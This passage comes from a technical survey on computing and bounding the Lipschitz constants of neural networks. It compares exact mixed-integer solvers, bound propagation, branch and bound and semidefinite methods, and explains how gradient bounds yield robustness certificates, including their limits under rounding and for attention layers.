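Such extreme numbers come from deep random networks. Kuang and colleagues also ran ECLipsE on a trained network, the three-layer digit classifier whose product bound they had lowered from 26.78 to 21.94 by rescaling. ECLipsE gave a bound of 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds, so rescaling alone achieved more than half of the improvement in about a tenth of the time. They expected LipSDP to take several times longer than ECLipsE. When they trained the network with an adaptive optimiser, the rescaled product bound nearly matched the semidefinite bounds.

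## Exact solvers, bound propagation and measured accuracy

Most comparisons so far pair an upper bound with a sampled gradient norm, and the true constant can lie anywhere between the two. For small ReLU networks, a solver can compute the constant exactly, which shows how far off the faster methods are. Exact solvers take exponential time in the worst case, and the largest networks they have handled have little more than a hundred hidden units.

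### LipMIP

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, writes the search for the largest gradient norm as such a program. The program describes the forward pass, which computes each unit's input from x, and the backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output to the inputs. A binary variable a for each hidden unit links the two passes, with a = 1 if the unit is on and a = 0 if it is off.

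Suppose the unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Two inequalities tie a to the sign of z:

l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u·a.

For a = 1 they become 0 ≤ z ≤ u, and for a = 0 they become l ≤ z ≤ 0. (The paper's appendix prints a different pair, which would exclude some real inputs. If z ranges from −3 to 1, for example, that pair allows neither value of a at z = −2.)

In the backward pass, the unit multiplies a gradient value g by its slope a. A product of two variables is not linear, but a is binary, so four linear inequalities can express y = a·g exactly. If g lies between m and M, with m ≤ 0 ≤ M, they are

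m·a ≤ y ≤ M·a and g − M(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ g − m(1 − a).

When a = 0, the first pair forces y to be 0 and the second pair allows it. When a = 1, the second pair forces y to equal g. The same four inequalities describe the forward pass, because a ReLU's output is a·z. They also handle the absolute values in the l1 norm of the gradient, since |v| = max(0, v) + max(0, −v).

For a network in general position, the optimum is the exact local constant in the l1 or l-infinity norm. The region must be bounded because the inequalities need finite values for l and u.

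Network B, max(0, x) − max(0, −x − 1), is small enough to solve by hand on the interval from −2 to 1. Its gradient is a_1 + a_2, and both units' inputs range from −2 to 1. The lower inequalities are

−2(1 − a_1) ≤ x and −2(1 − a_2) ≤ −x − 1.

Adding them removes x and gives a_1 + a_2 ≤ 1.5. Both variables are whole numbers, so their sum is at most 1, the true constant.

If the binary variables may take any value between 0 and 1, the program becomes an ordinary linear program, LipLP. For Network B, its optimum is 1.5. This is tighter than the 1.80 from HR-2, the partial second level of the Lasserre hierarchy, and takes much less computation. However, a longer interval weakens the inequalities, and LipLP gives 1.9 on [−10, 9]. LipLP is also weak on absolute values. For Network A on the square [−1, 1]², it gives 3, although the constant is 2.

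### Stopping early

Solvers for mixed-integer programs start by solving this linear relaxation. They then pick a binary variable with a fractional value, make two copies of the problem, one with the variable fixed at 0 and the other at 1, and repeat the process on each copy. The true maximum always belongs to one of the copies, so the largest optimum among the copies not yet split is a valid upper bound at any time. The best whole-number solution found so far gives a lower bound.

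The bound is valid whenever the solver stops, but in the tests of Jordan and Dimakis, stopping once the gap between the upper and lower bounds had fallen to 10% saved little time. On random networks with 32 hidden units, it took 356 seconds on average, compared with 363 for the exact answer. On trained networks with 50 hidden units, it took 51 seconds, compared with 60. Stopping at a gap of 100% took only 15 seconds on the trained networks, but the bounds were then 70% too high.

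### Propagating bounds through the gradient

Fast-Lip takes about two milliseconds, while LipMIP takes a minute. Fast-Lip starts with the forward interval calculation that finds which units are always on, always off or undecided. Jordan and Dimakis show that the rest is the same kind of calculation run backward through the chain rule.

The backward calculation starts at the output weights, which are known exactly. Suppose the gradient value at a unit lies between m and M. If the unit is always on, the interval stays the same, and if it is always off, the interval becomes 0. If it is undecided, the new interval runs from min(m, 0) to max(M, 0). Multiplying by a weight matrix combines these intervals as in the forward pass. At the inputs, each gradient coordinate has an interval, and adding up the largest absolute value from each interval gives the l-infinity bound.

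Intervals lose the connections between quantities that depend on the same slopes. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, keep some of these connections by using linear functions as bounds. Let g be the gradient value at an undecided unit with slope u, and suppose g lies between a negative number m and a positive number M. Then

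m(M − g)/(M − m) ≤ u·g ≤ M(g − m)/(M − m).

Shi and colleagues prove that no valid linear bounds are tighter than these. RecurJac, an improved version of Fast-Lip, uses the constants m and M instead.

The difference matters when terms partly cancel. Suppose m = −1.5 and M = 1.5, and one input feeds two units with weight 1. The first unit is undecided and has gradient value g, while the second is always on and has gradient value −g. The gradient coordinate for this input is ug − g. With constant bounds, each term can be anything from −1.5 to 1.5, so the result ranges from −3 to 3. With linear bounds,

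ug − g ≤ (g + 1.5)/2 − g = 0.75 − g/2 ≤ 1.5,

and the same calculation for the lower bound gives −1.5. This is the exact range.

Bounds on single gradient coordinates can also prove that the output rises with an input throughout a region, by showing that the coordinate for that input is positive there. On a model that predicts income, Shi and colleagues proved for 98 of 100 test examples that the score for high income rises with weekly working hours, and RecurJac proved this for 95.

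Unlike LipLP, these methods don't connect the slope of an undecided unit to x. They relax the box bound with narrowed intervals, so their results can never be lower than it. For Network B on the interval from −2 to 1, both units are undecided and this box bound is 2.

### Branch and bound

Lowering the bound further requires splitting the region, because more units have a fixed state in a smaller region. *LipBaB* computes exact local and global Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks this way. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends the method to any continuous piecewise-linear activation.

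1. Take the part of the input space with the largest upper bound on the gradient norm.
2. Choose an undecided unit in the earliest layer that has one, and cut the part where that unit's input is zero. All earlier layers are linear there, so the cut is flat.
3. In each new part, check whether the cut has also settled other units.
4. Compute an upper bound for each new part with intervals. If no undecided units remain, the gradient is constant and its norm is exact.
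5. Discard every part whose bound is below the largest gradient norm found so far, and repeat.

For Network B on the interval from −2 to 1, a single split at x = 0, where the first unit switches, lowers the bound from 2 to 1, the true constant. To the right of 0, the first unit is on and the second unit's input, −x − 1, is at most −1, so the second unit is off and the gradient is exactly 1. To the left of 0, the first unit is off and the second is undecided, so the gradient is u_2, which is at most 1.

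Shi and colleagues also use branch and bound, but as they describe it, their method lacks step 3, so a split fixes one unit's slope and leaves the other units unchanged. To the right of 0, their method would still allow u_1 = u_2 = 1, so the bound for Network B would stay at 2 however many splits it made. The method can therefore reach the box bound for the starting intervals but not the true constant. Each split is simpler, though, and the method processes splits in batches.

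Region enumeration has to visit every linear region, while branch and bound can discard many at once. To get a good starting lower bound for a network with 24 hidden units that predicts wine quality, Splittgerber evaluated the gradient at five million points. This took under three seconds and found a norm of 1.677, close to the exact 1.74. The bound greatly reduced the number of parts the program had to store, but not the number of iterations, because any part whose upper bound exceeds the true constant has to be split anyway.

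### Errors against exact values

In 2020 Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure the errors of seven other methods in the l-infinity norm. The first networks they used distinguish handwritten ones from sevens and have 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units. They measured errors for these over a box extending 0.1 in each direction around a random point. The second networks were trained on synthetic data and have 10 inputs and 70 or 80 hidden units (the paper gives both figures). For these they used the cube of all inputs between 0 and 1.

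| Method | Guarantee | Error, ones and sevens | Error, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | lower bound | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | none | −37% | +28% |
| LipMIP | exact | 0 (69 s) | 0 (39 s) |
| LipLP | upper bound | +39% | +362% |
| Fast-Lip | upper bound | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | upper bound claimed | +114% | +39% |
| SeqLip | none | +120% | +99% |
| Product of layer norms | upper bound | +213% | +997% |

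The LipSDP figures in the table come from LipSDP-Network, the version with multipliers for pairs of units, which Pauli and colleagues showed to be invalid. The valid version, LipSDP-Neuron, has fewer multipliers to optimise, so its value cannot be lower and its errors would have been at least as large.

Exact values also let us measure how training changes the constant. On a two-input network with 80 hidden units, Jordan and Dimakis found that penalizing the squared weights led to a larger constant than using no penalty, while training on adversarial examples kept it lowest. They tested only one small dataset. The same comparison would be unreliable with loose bounds, because the bounds' errors grew during training.

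### Why the ranking changes

Fast-Lip and LipLP give tighter bounds on a small region, because fewer units are undecided. In these tests, LipSDP, SeqLip and the product return the same value for every box. The comparison therefore favours Fast-Lip on a box of radius 0.1 and LipSDP on the whole cube.

The choice of norm also affects the bound. Jordan and Dimakis converted LipSDP's l2 bound to an l-infinity bound by multiplying it by √d, which is 28 for the digit images but only 3.2 for the synthetic data.

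Training may also contribute. The digit networks were trained for 10 passes through the data with a penalty on large weights, while the synthetic ones were trained for 500 passes with no penalty. Even the product bound, which does not depend on the region or activation pattern, was far looser on the synthetic data.

When input changes are measured in the l1 norm, the Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value of any gradient coordinate. In this case, Fast-Lip's error on the digit networks was 43% and LipSDP's was 16,147%. Much of LipSDP's error comes from an unnecessary conversion. Jordan and Dimakis say they multiplied its l2 bound by √d here too, but that bound already holds without the factor because no coordinate can exceed the gradient's l2 norm. Without this factor, which is 28 for the digit networks, LipSDP's error would be about 480%. For random networks with 16 inputs, removing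 the factor of 4 reduces its error from 560% to about 65%, which is lower than Fast-Lip's 168%.

These measurements do not support a general ranking of LipSDP above Fast-Lip, although *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) states that LipSDP gives substantially stronger guarantees.

LipSDP does much better on global l2 constants, which it was designed to estimate. On the wine network with 24 hidden units, the exact constant is 1.74. LipSDP-Neuron gave 1.84, and the product of the layer norms gave 5.86. LipSDP-Network gave 1.30, a quarter below the true constant. On a network that predicts bicycle rentals, LipSDP-Network gave 5,895, while the exact value was 10,802. Splittgerber calls the wine result implausible but doesn't suggest a cause. The false inequality for pairs of units is a likely one.

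### Larger networks

Shi and colleagues compared the methods on networks with 16 inputs and increasing width. With 32 units per hidden layer, LipMIP computed the exact value, 12.13, in 16 seconds, and linear bound propagation gave 12.28 in 7 seconds. With 64 units, LipMIP did not finish within 1,000 seconds. Its upper bound was then 103, about three times the product of the layer norms, so stopping a solver early can leave a valid but useless bound. Linear bound propagation gave 17.45, and splitting lowered the bound to 16.30 in 14 seconds.

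They then ran their method on image classifiers. The table gives average l-infinity bounds for the neighbourhoods of 100 test images, without splitting.

| Network | Product of layer norms | RecurJac | Linear bounds | Time for linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
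| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

Splitting for up to a minute lowered the first bound from 688 to 397 but the second only from 5,473 to 5,459. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes the method with splitting as almost as tight as mixed-integer programming and able to scale to relatively large models. The evidence that the bounds are nearly exact comes from the network with 32 units per layer, where the bound was 1.2% too high even without splitting. The true constants for the image classifiers are unknown, and a bound of a million on CIFAR-10 is probably far too high.

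Exact computation has advanced more slowly. Splittgerber's program took almost 11 hours to compute the global l2 constant of the bicycle network, which has 13 inputs and 44 ReLU units in three hidden layers. The program did not finish within 12 hours on a wine network with 48 ReLU units. It took six minutes on a network of the same shape that sorts pairs of values instead of using ReLU, so the running time depends on more than size.

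For the sorting network, limiting every input to between −0.1 and 0.1 reduced the time from six minutes to five seconds and the constant from 4.23 to 3.32. With limits of −1 and 1, both were about the same as for the global problem.

Other recent work has produced new formulations and faster search, but not larger exact constants. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (Sbihi, Jan and Couellan, 2024) allows quadratic constraints in the mixed-integer program but leaves numerical tests for later. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) bounds many subproblems in parallel on a GPU, but verifies a network's outputs instead of its gradients. *GEAR* (2026) runs a similar search on a GPU for general nonlinear problems with bounded variables, which include maximising the norm-gradient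 polynomial over a box. Kuang and colleagues also point to an October 2026 method by Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler that combines an exponential-time search with semidefinite programming to tighten the semidefinite bounds.

The largest exact and near-exact results depend on the region and on how much the network has been pruned.

| Network | Region | Norm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 inputs, 44 hidden units | all inputs | l2 | exact, 11 hours (Splittgerber) |
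| 784 inputs, 60 hidden units | within 0.1 of a point | l-infinity | exact, 69 seconds (Jordan and Dimakis) |
| 8 inputs, 120 hidden units, 100 classes | within 0.1 of a point | l-infinity | exact, 98 seconds for one class against all others (Jordan and Dimakis) |
| 784 inputs, 400 hidden units, 95% of weights removed | all inputs | l-infinity | at most 5% too high (Latorre and colleagues) |
| 30 layers, 128 units per layer | very small ball | l2 | close to the gradient norm at the centre (Xu and Sivaranjani) |

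The last row reflects a general pattern. Kuang and colleagues mention that polynomial-time algorithms can compute local constants as accurately as desired for small enough radii, while bound propagation gives little information about large regions. The balls that matter in practice are difficult because they are usually large enough for many units to switch.

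## What a gradient bound does and does not certify

A bound on the gradient norm certifies a prediction only when combined with the margin, which is the winning class's lead over another class. If the bound is local, the certificate covers only altered inputs inside the region where the bound holds.

### The margin certificate

Let g be the score of the winning class minus the score of another class, and let m = g(x_0) be positive at an image x_0. Suppose g has Lipschitz constant at most L on the ball of radius R around x_0. For every x in this ball,

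g(x) ≥ m − L‖x − x_0‖,

which is positive as long as ‖x − x_0‖ is below m/L. The other class therefore cannot overtake within a distance of R or m/L, whichever is smaller. Repeating this for every other class and keeping the smallest radius certifies the prediction.

Leaving out R can produce a false certificate. Take

g(x) = 1 − max(0, x) − 9 · max(0, x − 0.3)

at x_0 = 0, where m = 1. The slope is at most 1 in absolute value up to x = 0.3 and −10 after that, so g reaches 0 at x = 0.37. On the ball of radius 0.3 we have L = 1 and m/L = 1, but the certificate stops at 0.3. On the ball of radius 1 we have L = 10, and the certified radius falls to 0.1. A larger ball can therefore give a worse certificate.

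Combining the bounds on the two balls gives the exact answer. At distance 0.3 the margin is still at least 0.7, and beyond that it falls at a rate of at most 10, so it stays positive for at least another 0.07. More generally, if L(s) bounds the constant on the ball of radius s, the margin at distance r is at least m minus the integral of L(s) from 0 to r.

*Lipschitz Thinking* gives a version of the certificate that uses a single Lipschitz constant L for the whole vector of scores. In the l2 norm, the certified radius is the gap between the top two scores divided by √2 · L. The √2 accounts for the top score falling while the other rises. Using a separate constant for each pair of classes gives a radius at least as large, but requires 45 constants for ten classes.

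The margin is a poor measure of robustness without the Lipschitz constant. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, *Lipschitz Thinking* compares an ordinary 56-layer network with one built to have a constant of at most 1. The ordinary network's margin is 10.2, but it drops to 0 within a distance of about 0.07, so the local constant is at least about 146. The other network's margin is only 0.34, but it certifies a radius of about 0.24.

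A certified prediction can still be wrong, since the certificate only shows that it is stable. Papers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's prediction is correct and certified at a given radius.

### A large constant does not prove fragility

The converse of the certificate is false. Take the earlier chain of 20 copies of the folding function max(0, 2x) − 2 · max(0, 2x − 1). It is a sawtooth T(x) that never leaves the range from 0 to 1 but has slopes of 2²⁰ and −2²⁰. Suppose the margin is

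g(x) = 1 − 0.001 · T(x).

The function g has a Lipschitz constant of about 1,049, so the certificate covers only input changes of less than 0.001. But g never falls below 0.999, so no input change of any size alters the prediction.

The constant 1,049 is exact, so a better method for bounding the gradient would not improve the certificate. The certificate is computed as if the margin could keep falling at the maximum rate, but here every fall is followed by a rise. A large gradient norm G at an input proves fragility only if the slope persists far enough from that input. For example, if g is linear on a ball around the input with radius larger than m/G, a step just longer than m/G in the direction of steepest descent changes the answer.

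### The objection to Lipschitz bounds as a defence

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, argued that the usual ways of computing Lipschitz bounds prevent networks from becoming very robust. Their criticism was of these methods, not of small constants, which are compatible with fitting the data. If images of two different classes are always more than c apart, a function with constant 2/c can classify all of them correctly under any change smaller than c/2. It equals 1 at each image of one class and −1 at each image of the other, and shrinks linearly to 0 at distance c/2. In CIFAR-10, 95% of images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class in the l2 norm, which would allow a radius of 2.29. Such a function memorises the images, though, and would probably do badly on new ones.

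Their objection concerns the product of layer norms. The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, but they prove that any ReLU network that computes it has a product of l-infinity layer norms of at least 2. The proof uses a quantity they call intrinsic variability, which is the sum of the absolute changes in a function's slope plus the absolute slopes at the two ends. For a line of slope 1 it is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and for |x| it is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. A ReLU cannot increase this quantity, and a weighted sum increases it by at most a factor of the sum of the absolute weights. A network with product k therefore has intrinsic variability of at most 2k. A zigzag with slopes 1 and −1 and n corners has intrinsic variability 2n + 2, so it needs a product of at least n + 1, even though its Lipschitz constant is 1.

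Huster and colleagues extend the limit to the l2 norm by claiming that a matrix's l2 norm never exceeds its l-infinity norm. This is false for the column (1, 1), whose l2 norm is √2 and whose l-infinity norm is 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites separate evidence for |x|, a later result by Anil, Lucas and Grosse that norm-constrained ReLU layers cannot represent this function while preserving the gradient norm.

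The semidefinite bound of Raghunathan and colleagues does better, because a network can represent |x| with a bound of 1. But Huster and colleagues give a function with Lipschitz constant 1 for which the bound is 2. As in Network B, the function's two hidden units are never active on the same input.

In their experiments on two-layer MNIST networks, penalizing the product enlarged the certified region at first, but a stronger penalty reduced accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certificates. The certificates were about as weak on the training images as on new ones, which suggests that the constrained networks were not flexible enough.

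Local constants resolve part of the objection, because only the corners near an image affect its certificate. On the interval from 1 to 3, the network for |x| has one unit on and one off, so the local bound is 1. Local constants help less when the ball contains many corners.

Changing the architecture removes the limit. Anil, Lucas and Grosse replaced ReLU with an activation that sorts its inputs in small groups. A network with this activation can compute |x| by mapping x to (x, −x), sorting the pair in descending order to get (|x|, −|x|), and keeping the first entry. Every layer has l-infinity norm 1. They proved that such networks can approximate any Lipschitz function without a larger bound. ReLU also works in a suitable residual layer, which adds its input to its output. The layer x − 2 · max(0, x) equals −|x|, and bounding the layer as a whole gives a constant of 1. According to *Lipschitz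 Thinking*, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb showed in 2025 that residual ReLU networks with constant 1 can approximate every real-valued function with that constant on a closed and bounded set.

### Networks trained for a small constant

A penalty during training can push weight matrices towards orthogonality, but it does not guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1. One alternative is to train an unconstrained square matrix θ for each layer and compute the weight matrix as exp(θ − θᵀ), which is always orthogonal. Hu and colleagues instead move the weights along the set of orthogonal matrices at each step. They approximate the matrix exponential with a few terms of its series and remove the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

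Training must also widen the margins, because a network with Lipschitz constant 1 but tiny margins can be certified only for tiny radii. Common loss functions encourage a margin of at least √2 · ε, where ε is the desired radius.

The table compares LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues' model, with two earlier designs. BRONet, from 2025, is a convolutional network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. LiResNet has no fixed limit, but its training objective penalises the product of its blocks' estimated Lipschitz constants. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

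| Images | l2 radius | Earlier network | LipNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | BRONet: 87.2%, 78.3% | 92.7%, 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | BRONet: 87.2%, 54.5% | 92.7%, 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | BRONet: 61.6%, 49.1% | 63.6%, 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | BRONet: 41.2%, 29.0% | 45.5%, 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | BRONet: 52.3%, 40.7% | 57.0%, 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | LiResNet: 18.8%, 14.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

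LipNeXt and BRONet both trained on extra synthetic images for CIFAR, but only BRONet did so for ImageNet. LipNeXt has 512 million parameters in the CIFAR rows and two billion in the ImageNet rows, compared with fewer than 90 million for the earlier networks.

These radii are small. An l2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image, alters each by about two-thirds of one brightness level out of 255. Even 108/255, or 0.42, is far below the radius of 2.29 that the distances between images would allow. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a measurement by Prach and Lampert that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds only about five percentage points of certified accuracy.

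Networks with smaller gradient bounds seem to resist actual attacks better. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) compared two CIFAR-10 networks, both about 45% accurate on unaltered images. The one with a bound of 15.2 kept more of its accuracy under large attacks than the one with a bound of 7,619.

One can also train with a tighter bound than the product. ul Abdeen and colleagues build LipSDP's matrix inequality into training, but to handle larger networks they split it into one condition per layer. By their theorem, the best value for each layer is then its squared l2 norm, which gives the product bound again.

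### Rounding errors

These certificates assume exact arithmetic. Software often estimates the l2 norm of a weight matrix with the power method, which approaches the true norm from below. Stopping early makes the Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes how Tobler, Syeda and Murray exploited flaws in one widely used certifier. The certifier reported 98.42% of MNIST test images as certified at radius 1.58, although many had adversarial examples within that distance.

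A certificate can be false even when its Lipschitz constant is correct. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified program that used exact arithmetic. The network still ran in floating point, where outputs jump between representable numbers, so no Lipschitz condition holds. Someone who controls the weights can exploit this to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii.

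Murray corrects for rounding by keeping the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and separately bounding the rounding error over the whole ball. If rounding changes g by at most δ anywhere in the ball, the safe radius is (m − 2δ)/L, where m is the computed margin. The 2δ accounts for an error of up to δ at both x_0 and the altered input.

### Verifying the output directly

Direct verification bounds the minimum of g on the ball without using the gradient. This minimum is never below m − LR, so an exact verifier certifies everything that a gradient bound does. It would also certify the sawtooth, though a relaxation that takes less compute might not. Interval propagation, for example, treats the two units in each fold as independent, so its upper bound on T doubles with every copy and reaches 2²⁰.

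*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) studies classifiers that take the sign of a polynomial. The best attack maximises a polynomial in the perturbation z, whereas the variables of the norm-gradient polynomial are the slopes and a direction. For degree-2 polynomials in n inputs, the paper's algorithm either finds an attack within C√(log n) · ε, for some constant C, or proves that there is none within ε.

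The algorithm replaces each z_i with a vector of length at most ε and solves a semidefinite program. It then uses random Gaussian draws to turn the vectors back into numbers, which preserves the objective's value on average. A typical coordinate has size at most about ε, but the largest of n can be about √(log n) times as big, so an attack may lie outside the original box. Awasthi and colleagues use a similar program to generate attacks on two-layer ReLU networks.

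For larger ReLU networks, most verifiers propagate linear bounds on the output. These methods work well for l-infinity changes but can be very loose for l2 changes, because they first enclose the l2 ball in a box. Consider

f(x) = max(0, x_1) + … + max(0, x_100)

on the l2 ball of radius 1 around zero, where the true maximum is 10. On the enclosing box, the usual linear bound is max(0, x_i) ≤ (x_i + 1)/2. Summing over all coordinates gives f(x) ≤ (x_1 + … + x_100)/2 + 50, which is at most 55 on the ball.

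*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a semidefinite relaxation to derive a tighter constant term for the l2 ball. The new term adds one parameter per layer and can be up to √n times smaller for n units. In this example it is 5 instead of 50, and the bound becomes 10, which is exact. The gradient bound is also exact here, because f has l2 Lipschitz constant √100 = 10.

On a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 units, which is too large for ordinary semidefinite verifiers, the bound-propagation method α-CROWN verified 2.5% of images. The product of layer norms verified 47.5% in almost no time, and SDP-CROWN verified 63.5%, taking 73 seconds per image. The product can only do this well if the layer norms are small. For an ordinary network with a product in the hundreds of thousands, it would certify almost no images.

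*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) computes the exact l2 distance from an input x_0 to the decision boundary. It mainly studies networks whose activation is a power, such as t², so the boundary between two classes is the set of zeros of a polynomial g. At the boundary point nearest to x_0, the vector from x_0 is parallel to the gradient of g, which gives a system of polynomial equations. The method finds all complex solutions by tracking them from those of a simpler system, then keeps the real solution nearest to x_0.

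For g(x) = 1 − x² at x_0 = 0, the solutions of g(x) = 0 are −1 and 1, so the distance to the nearest one is 1. The local Lipschitz constant on the ball of radius R is 2R, so a single gradient bound certifies a radius of at most the smaller of R and 1/(2R), which is never above 0.71. The difficulty of computing the exact distance is measured by the number of complex solutions to the equations for the nearest point. This number is 1 for a line and 4 for a general ellipse, and its standard upper bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

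| Method | Best suited to | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound and margin | networks with a small known constant | a safe radius for any input in the region | one run of the network per input |
| Awasthi and colleagues | degree-2 polynomial classifiers | an attack, or a proof that there is none within a smaller radius | one semidefinite program per input |
| Chiu and colleagues | ReLU networks and l2 changes | a lower bound on the margin in one ball | about a minute per image in the example above |
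| Alexandr and colleagues | small polynomial networks | the exact distance to the boundary | can grow exponentially with the number of inputs |

A gradient bound takes more work at the start than direct verification, but it applies to a whole region. Chen and colleagues certified thousands of test images with 45 bounds, while a direct verifier has to start again for each image. The bound also limits the difference between the outputs at any two inputs in a convex region, even if neither was known in advance, as the control applications require. The number of separately verified balls needed to cover the region would grow exponentially with the dimension.

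### Attention layers

Transformers process a sequence of vectors called tokens. In a standard self-attention layer, each output is a weighted average of linearly transformed tokens. The weights come from softmax, which exponentiates a score for each token and divides each result by the sum of them all. The scores are inner products between transformed tokens, so the input is multiplied by itself.

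Dot-product self-attention has an unbounded gradient because it multiplies tokens together. With three one-dimensional tokens x, t and −t, and all weight matrices equal to 1, the first output averages the tokens with weights proportional to e^(x²), e^(xt) and e^(−xt). At x = 0 all three weights are 1/3, and the output changes with x at the rate 1/3 + 2t²/3. This rate is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. It grows without limit as t increases, so there is no global Lipschitz constant.

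The constant is finite on a bounded set of inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that restricting the inputs this way matters little in practice because a transformer has only finitely many possible inputs. The constant's size is a bigger problem than this restriction.

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derive a bound that depends on the attention weights. Let P be the matrix of these weights, with one row p per token. Let X hold the tokens, A the matrix that determines the scores, and V the matrix that transforms the tokens before averaging. The l2 gradient norm is at most

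‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · max ‖diag(p) − pᵀp‖),

where the maximum is over the rows. The last factor is at most 1/2. It is close to 0 when a token attends almost entirely to one token or spreads its attention evenly over very many.

In the example with t = 10, the true norm is about 67 and this formula gives 134. Two earlier bounds that Yudin and colleagues quote give 625 and 4,800. The bound of 134 holds only at this one sequence, while the bound of 625 covers every sequence of three tokens of size up to 10. Yudin and colleagues point out that their bound extends to nearby inputs by continuity, but a certificate would also need a limit on how much the attention weights change within a given ball of inputs. They tested the bound on single attention layers of ViT-L, a vision transformer with about 300 million parameters.

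Newhouse and colleagues trained transformer language models with up to 145 million parameters, enforcing a bound on the whole network throughout training. They modified attention so that it has a finite Lipschitz constant. A model with a bound below 10 predicted 21% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴, which is useless as a certificate. The true constant may be far smaller, because the bound combines the worst cases of all the layers. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in this model was 160.

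*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) constructs attention layers that resemble steps of gradient descent. These layers have Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded set if the step size is small enough for that set. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, no known transformer has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Instead of using attention, LipNeXt shifts some features to neighbouring positions.

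Randomised smoothing can certify a transformer without any bound on the network itself. It classifies many copies of the input, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the class with the most votes. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy is assigned to a given class, and let Ψ⁻¹ be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. As a function of the input, Ψ⁻¹(p) has an l2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any network. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the top two classes, the certified l2 radius is 0.64. The guarantee applies to the vote rather than to the original network, and it holds only with a chosen level of confidence because the probabilities are estimates. Raising that confidence takes more runs of the network for every input.
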